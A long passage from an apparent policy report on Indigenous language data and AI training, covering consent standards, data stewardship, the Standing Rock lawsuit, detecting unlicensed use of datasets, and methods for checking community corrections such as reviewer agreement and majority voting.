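Before a community can sue, it needs evidence that a company used its data. A model that writes good Māori could have learned it anywhere. A community can make misuse easier to detect by preparing for it in advance. It could write 100 pairs of equally correct sentences, toss a coin to decide which sentence of each pair goes into the licensed dataset, and keep the other secret. A model that has never seen the dataset should find the published sentence more probable in about 50 pairs, with a standard deviation of:

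√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5

A result of 65 or more would occur by chance less than once in 500 tests. The method may miss a model that was trained on each sentence only once, and it requires the model's probabilities, which owners of closed models often don't provide.

A community can also give each licensee a slightly different copy of the dataset, so that a leaked copy would show which licensee it came from. If the text has ten places where either of two wordings is correct, the community can make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 distinct copies. It doesn't need to add mistakes to the data, which would defeat the purpose of a correction.

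Even a community that wins its case may not get its data out of the model. Training spreads what a model learns from a sentence over billions of parameters and mixes it with what the model learned from everything else. The only certain remedy is to retrain without the data, which a company is unlikely to do with a frontier model for one small language. Developers can train a model to stop repeating certain material, but people can often recover it later. Removing data from Whisper is even harder because thousands of people have downloaded the model, and their copies would stay the same if OpenAI retrained its own.

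American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete whole models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. The case involved deceived consumers and a company much smaller than a frontier AI developer, so a language community can take only limited encouragement from it. A contract that requires deletion, with a large fixed penalty for breaking it, would be a more dependable threat.

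### What frontier companies have accepted

No frontier developer appears to have agreed to train on data under the Kaitiakitanga, Nwulite Obodo or Esethu terms. OpenAI has signed licences with large news publishers, so the companies have no objection in principle to paying for data or accepting restrictions, but those publishers have vast archives and the money to sue. Te Hiku's standard terms also forbid building Māori language models, which is what a frontier company would want to do with the data, so it would need a separate agreement.

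Te Hiku has not sought such a deal. It has turned down companies that wanted to commercialise its data, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service. Its lack of a deal is therefore weak evidence about what a more willing community could get.

Google has come closest to supporting this approach. *A voice for the future* (University of Waikato, 2025) reports that Google gave Keegan a grant for work on "Protocols for responsible Māori language technologies". Google attached no conditions and took no share of the voice. But the grant doesn't stop Google from training on any Māori-language data it finds.

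In July 2026 Google also announced a collaboration with Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission, to improve how Google Maps pronounces Māori place names, according to Tukaki (2026) in *#tereo*. This supports the idea that companies will go to a language body for expertise they lack. Two years earlier, Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop (2024) that obviously no proficient Māori speakers had worked on OpenAI's and Google's tools, or the companies would not have released such bad pronunciation.

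### Whether to restrict or release

Supporters of permissive licences worry that restrictions will keep a language out of the products its speakers use. New Zealand's government wants a million people to speak basic Māori by 2040, and many of those learners will practise with whatever software is on their phones. If companies can get data only in standard Māori, children in Waikato will hear their own dialect even less.

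Restrictions can also hurt the people they should help. Masakhane, a network of researchers in African languages, built translation systems with JW300, a collection of texts from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. The site's terms turned out to forbid gathering texts this way, and the owners refused permission. Volunteers working on their own languages lost one of their best sources.

Some Māori criticise Māori organisations for the same reason. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Karaitiana Taiuru calls Māori perhaps the biggest culprits in the digital colonisation of the language. He complains that the people who created Māori terms for Android phones and Samsung printers did not share them, and that an online dictionary charges its users. He also regards voice recognition of Māori as colonisation, whoever builds it.

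Supporters of restriction reply that openness mostly benefits people who already have computers, engineers and capital. Mahelona compares it to national parks, which governments created by taking Indigenous land for the "public good". At the Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig similarly warned that the value of the data will leave Māori communities if they keep giving it to companies that "don't care about us" (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). A community that withholds its archive can still release it later, but Iceland can't take back the texts it has already released.

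So far, neither side's main prediction has come true in New Zealand. Te Hiku's restrictions have not kept Māori out of ChatGPT or led OpenAI to negotiate, probably because the web already had enough Māori text. Much less South Sámi material exists outside a community archive. Withholding such an archive could keep the language out of frontier models almost entirely, but it would also leave a company that wanted a model with good South Sámi no other source. Few companies are likely to want that enough to negotiate, so a very small community takes a greater risk by withholding its data.

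A community can set different terms for different material. Word lists, spelling rules and a language council's rulings are useful only if people adopt them, and copyright protects them poorly, so it makes sense to publish them for every developer to copy. Recordings of elders may contain family history or sacred knowledge, and a company could not replace them. It is worth releasing these only under a signed agreement, even if nobody ever offers to pay.

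## Who consents and decides for a language

A community that releases recordings only under a signed agreement needs someone with the authority to sign it. AI companies assume in their standard terms that the user has that authority. A Lakota teacher who clicks "agree" and later rates a translation of a grandmother's story may be releasing the story for training without the consent of the rest of the family.

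### What one person can agree to

People can share their own sentences and voices, or tell ChatGPT that a plural is wrong, without anyone's permission. A collection of several thousand corrections is different because it can determine which dialect and spelling a model uses with everyone else, including speakers who never agreed to it.

Elders who recorded their voices years ago may have agreed to something unlike AI training. Someone who gave a radio interview in 1965 consented to a broadcast and could not have known that the recording might be used to train a chatbot. Data protection law does little for families once the speakers have died. The EU's rules let living people demand the deletion of their recordings in some circumstances, but they do not cover the dead.

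A person may also know a song or the story of a sacred place without having the right to pass it on. The North Dakota Council on the Arts' *Project underway revisits century-old recordings made at Standing Rock* describes how the Lakota elder Red Weasel conferred with his peers before anyone recorded their sacred songs. They agreed only after much deliberation, which an "agree" button doesn't allow for.

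### Free, prior and informed consent, CARE and OCAP

The usual international standard for such decisions is free, prior and informed consent, which comes from the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007). Consent is free if nobody pressures the community, prior if the request comes before the work starts and leaves time for discussion, and informed if the community understands what will happen to its material. The community may refuse, or agree to only part of the request.

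Suppose a university wants to collect 500 corrected chatbot answers in an Indigenous language and send them to OpenAI. Under the standard of free, prior and informed consent, it must approach the community before it recruits any speakers. It must explain that nobody can reliably remove a sentence from a trained model and that OpenAI will sell access to the model. The consent isn't free if the university hints that its language course depends on the community agreeing.

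The CARE principles cover the whole life of the data. They were drafted at a workshop in Botswana in November 2018, according to ELOKA, a data service for Arctic communities. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) says the alliance published them in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all four FAIR requirements and still bring no benefit to the people it came from. LINCS's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* criticises FAIR for ignoring differences in power and history.

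CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Collective benefit would mean that the university gives the community something it can use, such as its own copy of the 500 answers. Authority to control means that the community decides who receives them, and Sunawi's *CARE Principles* explicitly includes languages in the data that Indigenous peoples have a right to govern. Responsibility requires openly available evidence of how the data has helped, according to the University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data*, so the university would have to publish which company received the answers and what came of it. Ethics puts people's rights and wellbeing first at every stage, so the university should leave out an answer containing family history even if it would make an excellent training example.

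First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre (2022) has been their steward since 2010. Under OCAP, a First Nation owns its information collectively. The guide *Ownership, Control* explains that control covers data from collection to destruction, and that First Nations must have access to information about themselves wherever it is. Possession protects the other rights by keeping the data within First Nation jurisdiction. Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku Media makes a similar argument in IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence*. He compares data to land and warns that peoples who lose control of their data will be "landless in the digital world".

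Possession is the hardest of these requirements for a frontier company to meet, because the company needs its own copy of the answers to train on them. A First Nation that follows OCAP strictly could keep the corrected answers on its own server and use them to fine-tune an open-weight model. It could also use them to test closed models, since testing requires sending only the prompts.

A company can ignore all three standards without penalty unless a contract or a law adopts them.

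### Who can act as data steward

A data steward is the person or body that decides, on a community's behalf, who may use its data and how. At least six kinds of organisation could do this.

| Steward | Source of its mandate | Whom it answers to | Whom it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribal authority | Election and its own laws | Enrolled members | Speakers in other tribes, relatives without membership |
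| Language academy or council | Law or official appointment | Usually the government or parliament that appoints it | Dialect speakers, younger speakers |
| Broadcaster | Its archive and its audience | Its owners, such as Te Hiku's five iwi | Speakers from other regions |
| University or archive | Research and preservation | Its board and funders | Families unaware that it has a relative's recordings |
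| State ministry | National law and budget | Ministers and voters, most of whom may not speak the language | Speakers abroad, communities in conflict with the state |
| Volunteer group | Its own initiative | Its active members, if anyone | Elders who are not online, newcomers |

An elected tribal authority has the strongest claim to represent people, but few languages are confined to one tribe or state. The Sámi parliaments of Norway, Sweden and Finland therefore run a joint language body, Sámi Giellagáldu. Such a body is well placed to settle a question of South Sámi grammar, but it has a weaker claim to decide what happens to a recording of someone's grandfather.

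Archives often hold the widest range of dialects. Ngā Taonga, New Zealand's national audiovisual archive, has nearly 800,000 items. It asks the guardians of Māori material what uses they are comfortable with (Waatea News, *Taonga Māori priority for digital archive*, 2024). It has since published an online collection of dialect recordings with the permission of rights holders and guardians (Ngā Taonga Sound & Vision, *Reo Māori dialects explored in new online audiovisual collection*). The Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound is working with Te Hiku on automatic transcription (University of Auckland, *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test*, 2024). An archive that already knows the guardians can ask them about AI far more quickly than a company that must first find them.

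Ministries have money and can serve several languages at once. In 2025, India's Ministry of Tribal Affairs launched Adi Vaani, a translator for Santali, Bhili, Mundari and Gondi. The *UNPFII 2026 Update Brief* from IMUNA, an American Model United Nations organisation, praises Adi Vaani because tribal research institutes and community experts collected and checked the data. But checking data gives a community less control than deciding whether to release it, and experts who work for a ministry are accountable to that ministry.

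None of the six automatically represents the diaspora or learners. A Greenlandic family in Copenhagen may depend more on a chatbot for practice than a family in Nuuk, where they are surrounded by speakers, but a council in Nuuk has little reason to think of the family in Copenhagen. Learners may also be the most frequent users of the corrected model. They know which tools they need but can't judge grammar well, so a steward could consult them about tools and leave grammar to fluent speakers.

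A community can also divide the work. An elected body could decide what to release, a language council could decide which forms are correct, and an archive could control who has a copy.

### The Radio New Zealand recordings

Te Hiku Media, Radio New Zealand (RNZ) and Ngā Taonga shared the decisions when Te Hiku wanted to use old RNZ recordings to train its speech tools on more dialects. RNZ had shared its archive with other media before, but never to develop AI. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) reports that RNZ and Te Hiku signed an agreement in December 2023 on the basis for access. Ngā Taonga, which looks after the recordings, then consulted Māori in an online meeting and in conversations with individuals and iwi. The three organisations agreed on four conditions, which they announced in September 2024.

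The first is that nobody should gain financially from access to the recordings. This rules out any ordinary deal with a frontier company. Its implications for Te Hiku's own tools are less clear. If Te Hiku charged a business for transcription by a recogniser trained partly on these recordings, some of the fee might count as a gain from access. RNZ does get something in return, because it plans to use Te Hiku's technology in its own work.

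Under the second condition, RNZ supplies only unrestricted material that it has already broadcast. This excludes anything a family gave to the archive on special terms. The first batch came from a collection that was already open to the public. But the speakers had agreed only to a broadcast, so the condition would give them little protection without the consultation.

Under the third condition, Te Hiku may not rebroadcast the recordings or reuse them in any way the parties have not agreed to. A recogniser trained on them complies because it transcribes other people's speech and does not play back the originals. Training a chatbot on the transcripts would be a new use, so Te Hiku would presumably have to ask permission again.

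The last condition is a review of whether the tools have improved at dialects and at transcription, particularly of names no longer in use. This lets the people Ngā Taonga consulted find out whether the recordings served their purpose. Few agreements with AI companies include anything similar.

The agreement is strong on informed consent, because it names one user and one purpose. It is weaker on prior consent, because RNZ and Te Hiku had signed their first agreement before the consultation began. The four conditions include neither an end date nor a procedure for withdrawing a recording.

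### Standing Rock and the Lakota Language Consortium

The Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit that produces dictionaries, textbooks and apps, recorded Lakota elders at Standing Rock, a reservation in North and South Dakota. The elders signed releases with hardly any limits. The Consortium's founders, Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, are not Native American. Ullrich began working with Delores Taken Alive, a fluent elder, in 2005.

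After his grandmother died in 2020, Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher, asked for her recordings. He told Schafer (2024), in *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials*, that Ullrich said he could not share them without a grant. Taken Alive then posted a lesson on the learning app Memrise, based on the consortium's grammar book, which had used his grandmother as a source. Memrise deleted the lesson in January 2021 after a copyright notice from the consortium.

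Taken Alive argues in Lakota Language Reclamation Project's *Ochethi Shakowin Data Sovereignty* that his grandmother's words also belong to her ancestors and descendants, so her signature could not give them to an outside organisation. When the consortium put a recording of her on YouTube, he asked it to consult his father, who administers her estate. It replied, "We have permission from Delores herself." Poor elders may need the $25 to $50 an hour that outside organisations pay, so their consent may not be entirely free. He calculates that the consortium's revenue from sales and services was about $1.35 million over five years. He wants outsiders to ask permission and pay royalties.

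The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe banned the consortium from its lands in May 2022 and later sued it in tribal court. Six of the seven claims are for breach of contract. The seventh relies on the tribe's 2015 Cultural Resource Code, which forbids the sale of cultural resources on the reservation. The code's definition of cultural resources may include intangible ones that represent the Lakota and Dakota language.

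The Lakota Language Consortium replied in May with its *Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which argues that the contract claims were filed after a six-year deadline and that the code cannot apply to events before 2015. The most important argument for other communities is that the speakers knowingly licensed their own work in return for payment. The consortium argues that, under the tribe's reading of the code, a member would need the council's permission to sell a written story or dub a film into Lakota. It asks the court to limit the code to works that the tribe already owns. It also says that it sent the tribe 12 recordings in October 2022, with a permanent free licence to use them. No ruling appears to be public.

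Both sides include Lakota people. mctlaw's *Lakota Language Consortium Asks Court to Throw Out Standing Rock Lawsuit* names the consortium's board chair as Tipiziwin Tolman, and University of Victoria's *Tipiziwin Tolman, a Standing Rock Lakota and Dakota tribal member, appointed* (2025) identifies her as an enrolled member of the Standing Rock tribe. In 2023 the consortium lodged an ethics complaint against Taken Alive and his wife, accusing them of a campaign to defame it. Nine tribes wrote in support of the couple, and the state board let the couple keep their teaching licences. The Oglala Sioux Tribe, which has schools that work with the consortium, did not write. A company that asked the Lakota for consent could get a different answer on each reservation.

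The consortium is right that a council should not control every story its members tell. But under the consortium's reading, the code's reference to language would add little, since the tribe can already protect what it owns. A court could distinguish a member who sells a story from an outside organisation that acquires permanent rights to many members' voices. *Speaking Authorship*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, gives a reason to treat the organisation more strictly. It argues that the consortium, which has used millions of dollars in federal grants, now has significant influence over how Lakota develops, even beyond Standing Rock.

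The case concerns books and recordings, but the same releases could matter for AI. A release that one speaker signed in 2007 lets the consortium, and anyone acting with its permission, use the recordings "in all current or future formats" for any lawful purpose. The wording appears to allow the consortium to license them to an AI company without asking the families, although nothing in the motion suggests that it has. The tribe has a free licence to the 12 recordings, but this would not let it object. A model trained on the consortium's books would also learn the consortium's spelling. Taken Alive uses a different spelling system, so he might consider much of the model's Lakota wrong.

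Anyone collecting corrections or recordings can avoid much of this by asking both the speaker and the community's steward to sign a release. The release should list the permitted uses and specify whether they include AI training. It should also guarantee the family a copy and name a relative to make decisions after the speaker's death.

### Data commons and the Mila gathering

UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre in New York, are promoting data commons as a more permanent way for communities to make these decisions. In a data commons, a community decides collectively how others may use its data and receives the benefits. The three organisations held a meeting in New York on 22 September 2026, and UNESCO published the meeting's conclusions on 21 October. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) summarises the main conclusion as a shift from including Indigenous peoples to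 giving them power over decisions from the earliest stages of a system's design.

AIthropology Lab points out that none of this is binding, and that a technology company helped run a discussion about data that companies want. The organisers partly anticipated the second concern. In the application form for their New Commons Incubator, they promise that the project partners will not collect, store or use data about Indigenous communities.

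The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* describes an incubator that will give five or six teams six months of workshops and mentoring, after which they will present their plans to possible funders. An earlier competition attracted more than 175 entries, far more than the incubator can take. The organisers say the programme will not create any commons itself, so a successful team will finish with a better proposal but will still need money to carry it out.

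Its application form shows how hard it is to prove consent. Applicants can show community support with a letter from a relevant Indigenous leader, a memorandum with a governing body, or documents showing broad support or free, prior and informed consent. Alternatively, an expert recognised by the steering committee can vet the proposal. Applicants need only one of these, though one leader's letter is much weaker evidence than a documented community decision, and an expert could approve a proposal that most speakers have never heard of.

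Indigenous technologists who met in July 2026 at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, focused on where data is stored. McLauchlan (2026), in *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, reports that participants in Mila's seven-week training programme presented tools designed to run inside a community without sending data outside its network. One was Portage, a platform for schoolteachers that is trained on cultural knowledge. Its co-creator Ali Lang said the team had built it on a data governance step that users go through at the start. The geneticist Krystal Tsosie, who is Diné (Navajo), argued that communities should set the research questions and keep their data on ancestral lands.

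Tools like Portage come close to meeting OCAP's standard of possession, and a small community could build such a tool without waiting for UNESCO. But corrections that never leave the network cannot reach a frontier model.

### Refusing and withdrawing

Some communities may not want AI models to use their language. The Pueblo of Jemez in New Mexico does not allow anyone to write its language, Towa, which probably keeps it out of text models better than any licence could. Keeping a language out of models is much harder once it is in print. When the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre asked Wikipedia to remove its article on palawa kani, a language the centre had reconstructed, the Wikimedia Foundation refused on the grounds that copyright does not cover a whole language.

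A community in that position can keep its archive offline, ask site owners to take down texts and block crawlers, and ask its members not to paste material into chatbots, but it cannot stop a member who disagrees. It could also ask AI companies to stop their products from answering in the language. A company could do this without retraining its models by running a language identifier on each reply and withholding any in that language. The identifier would make mistakes, and anyone could still run an open-weight model without it. Speakers who wanted to use the chatbot in their language would lose that option, so such a request should come from a body that can show it has asked them.

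Refusing to share a language also doesn't change what models write about the community in English. Miole and Park (2026) warn in the United Nations' magazine *UN Chronicle* that poor representation in training data may reduce thousands of distinct peoples to a few stereotypes. A community that withholds its language could still correct false claims about its history or where it lives.

A community may also withdraw its consent later. It can delete entries from a prompt list immediately, and whoever runs a fine-tuned open-weight model can remove the community's adapter. A frontier company can delete its stored copies and leave the material out of its next model, but a successor trained on the old model's answers could still learn some of it.

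A withdrawal clause should therefore require steps that a company can take. It could require the company to delete all stored copies within 30 days, exclude the material from every later training run, confirm both in writing, and stop offering models trained on it by a set date. The agreement should also let a speaker withdraw their own recording even if the rest of the community wants to keep it. Otherwise, collective consent would give individuals less protection than an ordinary contract.

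### The cost of waiting

The strongest practical objection to collective consent is that errors stay uncorrected while people deliberate. A mistranslated medical instruction could hurt someone within hours. RNZ, Te Hiku and Ngā Taonga took nine months from the first agreement to the announcement, and frontier companies often release several models in that time.

If a council meets every three months, a correction that arrives at a random time waits six or seven weeks on average. This adds little to the delay for web text, which may take more than a year to reach a model, but it is nearly all the delay for a correction list that can work the same day.

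A council can avoid most of this by giving permission in advance for whole classes of material. It could authorise two or three fluent speakers to release corrected words, spellings and example sentences every week, and keep decisions about recordings, stories and sacred knowledge for its full meetings. Iceland's writers' union did something similar when it agreed once on a method for handling manuscripts.

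A community's oldest speakers may die before it reaches a decision. The community can record them now, with their consent and their families' knowledge, and keep the recordings closed until it has decided who else may use them.

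## Checking the corrections themselves

Fluent speakers who are allowed to release corrections every week still need a way to decide which ones are right. A wrong correction can do more harm than the original error if a tool repeats it to every user. Even professional translations can contain many mistakes. FLORES is a widely used test set of about 2,000 sentences, which Meta hired professionals to translate into some 100 languages and later more than 200. For the earlier languages, reviewers scored a fifth of each translation, which had to reach 90 out of 100. For *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) had native speakers check the Hausa version. The speakers changed 632 of the 997 sentences in its first half. One sentence contained a word-for-word translation of the name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood,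 *Iyayen Tsararru*.

### Tests, guidelines and double review

A project should test reviewers before it counts their votes, because someone can speak a language well and still be a poor reviewer. Suppose a language council has settled the right answers for 20 sentences, and the pass mark is 18. Someone who normally judges 95 per cent of sentences correctly has a 92 per cent chance of passing, compared with under 4 per cent for someone who normally gets 70 per cent right. Some of the 20 should be correct sentences in other dialects, to check whether the reviewer rejects them.

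Reviewers also need written guidelines. Abdulmumin and colleagues told theirs to compare each translation with the English, look for omissions, additions and grammatical mistakes, and judge whether the result read naturally. The last check is most likely to catch a sentence like the South Sámi "I own red trousers". Guidelines should also settle choices that keep coming up, because two reviewers could otherwise keep reversing each other's corrections. In the isiZulu version of FLORES, for example, "January" appeared in English in some places and as *uJanuwari* or *uMasingana* in others.

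At least two people should review each correction without seeing each other's verdicts. If each accepts a bad correction one time in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, two reviewers will both accept it only one time in 25. But people who learned the language from the same teacher may well make the same mistakes, so double review is much better at catching slips than at catching shared bad habits.

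Seeing the proposed answer can also influence a reviewer. In *Reviewing recordings that are hard to understand, but likely correct?*, a discussion on Mozilla's forum, a volunteer points out that this happens when people check a recording while reading its text. In an unfamiliar accent, they may be unable to tell "kindly" from "currently". A project could reduce the effect by asking reviewers to write their own versions of a few sentences before they see the proposed versions.

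When reviewers disagree, someone with more expertise has to decide. *Oral to Web* (2026), a project that recorded 41 languages of Bangladesh, had a second speaker from each community check the recordings on the spot. Linguists transcribed them independently and then resolved their differences, and the community reviewed the finished dataset. In a correction project, the expert should also check a random sample of the corrections that both reviewers accepted, because reviewers who make the same mistake won't disagree about it.

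The project should record each correction's dialect, script and source, and who proposed and reviewed it. If a dictionary turns out to be bad, the project can find every correction that came from it. Contributors to Mozilla's Common Voice must state where they found each sentence, or write "self" if they made it up, according to Mozilla Foundation's *The New Common Voice Sentence Collector*.

### Agreement and chance

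Reviewers who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers, A and B, judge the same 100 sentences:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
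| A accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 sentences, so the observed agreement is 0.85. If A accepted 88 per cent of sentences at random and B accepted 87 per cent at random, they would still agree on about 78:

chance agreement = (0.88 × 0.87) + (0.12 × 0.13) = 0.7812

κ = (0.85 − 0.7812) ÷ (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31

Between them, the two checkers rejected 20 of the sentences, but both rejected only five of those, which is a poor result for people whose job is to find errors.

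Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If the reviewers had both accepted 45 sentences, both rejected 40 and split the other 15 as before, they would again have agreed on 85 per cent, but kappa would have been 0.70. A fixed pass mark therefore makes little sense, and reading the 15 disputed sentences is more useful. If most of them involve dialect, the guidelines need revising, and if one reviewer keeps missing the same ending, that person needs training. A high kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, since two people who make the same mistakes can still score 1.

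Abdulmumin and colleagues' volunteers changed 63 per cent of the sentences in the first half of the Hausa test set but only 7 per cent in the second. In Northern Sotho and isiZulu, the two halves needed similar amounts of correction. The first half of the Hausa may have been worse, or the reviewers may have been stricter with it. Having two people judge the same sample from each half could help to show which.

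### Awal and written Tamazight

Awal collects translations and recordings in Tamazight, which more than 40 million people speak in North Africa and abroad. Three organisations in Catalonia, where over 100,000 speakers live, launched it in 2024. *Awal* (Öktem and Boudichat, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of the project's first 18 months.

Registered users of Awal's website translate sentences into Tamazight from languages such as Catalan, French and English, or from Tamazight into those languages. They can write Tamazight in Latin letters or in Tifinagh, its official script in Morocco, and can label their dialect. They earn points for every character, and the points count towards a public ranking. Other users judge each translation's meaning, fluency and grammar, and a translation enters the validated collection after two approvals.

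By 13 June 2025 Awal had 286 registered users, but only 66 had contributed a translation. They had supplied 6,421 translations, of which 2,182 (34 per cent) had two approvals. Awal had also collected three hours of speech through Common Voice, and volunteers had validated two of those hours.

More than 3,500 of the translations came from a single launch weekend in February 2024, but the average over the next 16 months was only about 180 a month. Öktem and Boudichat's interviews suggest some reasons for the drop. Many fluent speakers did not trust their own writing. Even people who text their families in Tamazight said they "don't write correctly", and most had never had the chance to learn Tifinagh. Most of the material therefore came from linguists, academics and activists. Volunteers may also have grown tired, but the study did not measure this.

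Contributors wrote 3,992 of the translations in Latin letters and 2,429 in Tifinagh, and a reviewer who reads only one script cannot check translations in the other. Awal offered five dialect labels: Standard Moroccan Tamazight, Central, Tarifit, Tachelhit and "Other". Many speakers abroad did not know the standard. Academics advised against using any dialect labels because they considered the written language already unified. Speakers also mixed in Moroccan Arabic or the language of the country they lived in, and finding a Tamazight equivalent could require research across several dialects. Awal was publicized mainly in Catalan, which limited its reach in Morocco, France and Belgium, and Morocco's royal institute for Amazigh culture did not answer its requests to work together.

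Öktem and Boudichat now recommend concentrating on academics and activists while teaching more people to write. In *Correcting the Tamazight Portions of FLORES+ and OLDI Seed Datasets*, Öktem, Farhi and colleagues (2025) corrected 36 per cent of the sentences in the current version of FLORES and 40 per cent of those in a related training set. Two of the five authors were freelance translators. A small expert group like this can correct a lot of text, but it may also set its own preferences as the norm, so Awal would still need other speakers to review the group's work.

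### Common Voice's two votes

Common Voice has used a similar rule on a much larger scale. Up to three people listen to each recording, and the first verdict to get two votes wins (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019, *Common Voice*). Recordings without a decision go into a group called "other", which the official training and test sets leave out. Sentences need approval from two of three reviewers before anyone can record them. This review matters in Pashto because people often replace or drop eight letters that are missing from their keyboards. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) warns that such spellings lead readers to mispronounce the words.

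*Huqariq* (2022), a project for Indigenous languages of Peru, used almost the same rule but gave the votes to linguists who were native speakers.

| Project | Material | Reviewers | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | Recordings | Any contributor | First verdict to get two votes, from up to three people |
| Common Voice | Sentences to read aloud | Volunteers | Two approvals from three people |
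| Huqariq | Recordings | Native-speaker linguists | Two matching votes, after an automatic check for noise and silence |
| Awal | Translations | Registered users | Two approvals |
| Oral to Web | Transcriptions | Linguists, then the community | Experts resolve differences, then the community accepts the dataset |

If each voter is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong in only 2.8 per cent of cases:

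(3 × 0.1² × 0.9) + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three people vote independently and each is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the majority is still wrong 21.6 per cent of the time. So the choice of voters can matter more than the number of votes, particularly for corrections. A Common Voice reviewer compares a recording with the text on the screen, while someone judging a corrected sentence often has only their own knowledge to compare it with.

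*Discussion of new guidelines for recording validation*, a 2019 draft by volunteers, advises reviewers to be strict about words and lenient about accents. They should reject "We're going" if the text has "We are going", but be cautious about rejecting a pronunciation they have never heard. If they are unsure, they should skip the recording. Correction projects could also let reviewers skip items, because a reviewer who has to guess adds noise.

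Reviewing tends to fall behind collecting. Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash (2026), in *From Scarcity to Scale*, found that Common Voice had 2,769 hours of Pashto speech in December 2025, of which volunteers had validated 35 per cent. The rate was 27 per cent for Urdu and 87 per cent for Persian. Almost 1.6 million Pashto clips still needed votes from reviewers. Playing each clip to two people would take about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. A correction project with a similar backlog should stop collecting for a while and ask its contributors to review.

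### Dialect differences are not errors

Recording a dialect form as an error can teach a model to avoid it. Suppose 60 of 100 Quechua contributors say *allku* for "dog" and 40 say *ashko*, and each marks the other word as wrong. A reward model trained on their corrections will learn that people prefer *allku* 60 per cent of the time. Training a language model with that reward model would then push it towards *allku* for everyone, including speakers who only say *ashko*.

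The same mistake can occur in tests. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (Lau, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a sentence in Norway's two written standards, *Har jeg dekket meg med sang og harpespill* in Bokmål and *Har eg dekt meg med song og harpespel* in Nynorsk. Four of the eight words differ, so a recogniser that wrote perfect Bokmål would have a 50 per cent word error rate against the Nynorsk version. When Lau and colleagues tried a Bokmål recogniser on a mostly Nynorsk test, it substituted a different word 35 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent on a mostly Bokmål test. Most of the substitutions were valid Bokmål spellings.

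A correction list needs to store several valid answers, each labeled with its dialect and script. An entry for "I" in Norwegian would have two accepted forms, *jeg* for Bokmål and *eg* for Nynorsk, and no rejected one. Each form also needs a status, such as "correct", "discouraged by the language council", "wrong in every dialect" or "undecided". Only forms that are wrong in every dialect should automatically become rejected answers in training. The council can decide separately whether to train against the forms it discourages.

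Alternative written forms of the same sentence belong in separate fields. Many speakers of Taiwanese Southern Min can read only Chinese characters or only Latin letters, so volunteers put both versions into every Common Voice prompt to let anyone take part. Readers said each sentence once, so the recording didn't match the text, which contained it twice.

Common Voice has had labels for variants of a language since 2022. Mozilla Foundation's *Languages and Common Voice* says that each language community decides whether to use these labels and which variants to include, initially up to ten per language. Someone must also check that the labels are correct. *GlotLID* (2023) reports that the FLORES file labelled as Central Atlas Tamazight was actually in Standard Moroccan Tamazight, and that a native speaker confirmed the error.

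Cleaning a dataset can also remove correct forms. In *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), native speakers of Kikuyu helped engineers tell genuine accent marks from corrupted spelling. Without their help, a program might have deleted real letters.

### Text written by a model

Contributors sometimes paste in a model's output to save time or because they trust it more than their own writing. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that the professional Hausa translators had done this, because several wrong words in the FLORES test set matched Google Translate's. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) describes an earlier check for copying, in which the test set's creators compared translations with the output of two translation engines and rejected sentences that were very close to one engine's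 version and unlike the other's. After this and other checks, 45 languages needed new translations. A community can use the same method, but it only catches text from engines the community checks against.

General-purpose models are poor at spotting machine translation. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* tested three leading models from 2025 on Swahili. The best result came from Gemini 2.5 Pro on conversational text, where it caught 46 per cent of the machine translations but also flagged 23 per cent of the human ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contributions are pasted:

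pasted contributions flagged = 100 × 0.46 = 46

honest contributions flagged = 900 × 0.23 = 207

More than four-fifths of the accusations would be false. Detectors trained for the task did better, especially on passages of several sentences. One detector's score on the conversational Swahili rose from 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.84, but it had trained on output from the same translation systems. It is therefore better to check a contributor's longer passages than single sentences, and to treat the result as a reason to ask the person, not as proof.

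Awal's website has a button that fills in a machine translation for the user to correct. This helps people who don't know how to begin, but edited drafts often keep the machine's phrasing. The points system adds to this problem because a long, lightly edited draft earns more than a short, careful sentence. Awal could record which translations began as machine drafts and award points only after approval.

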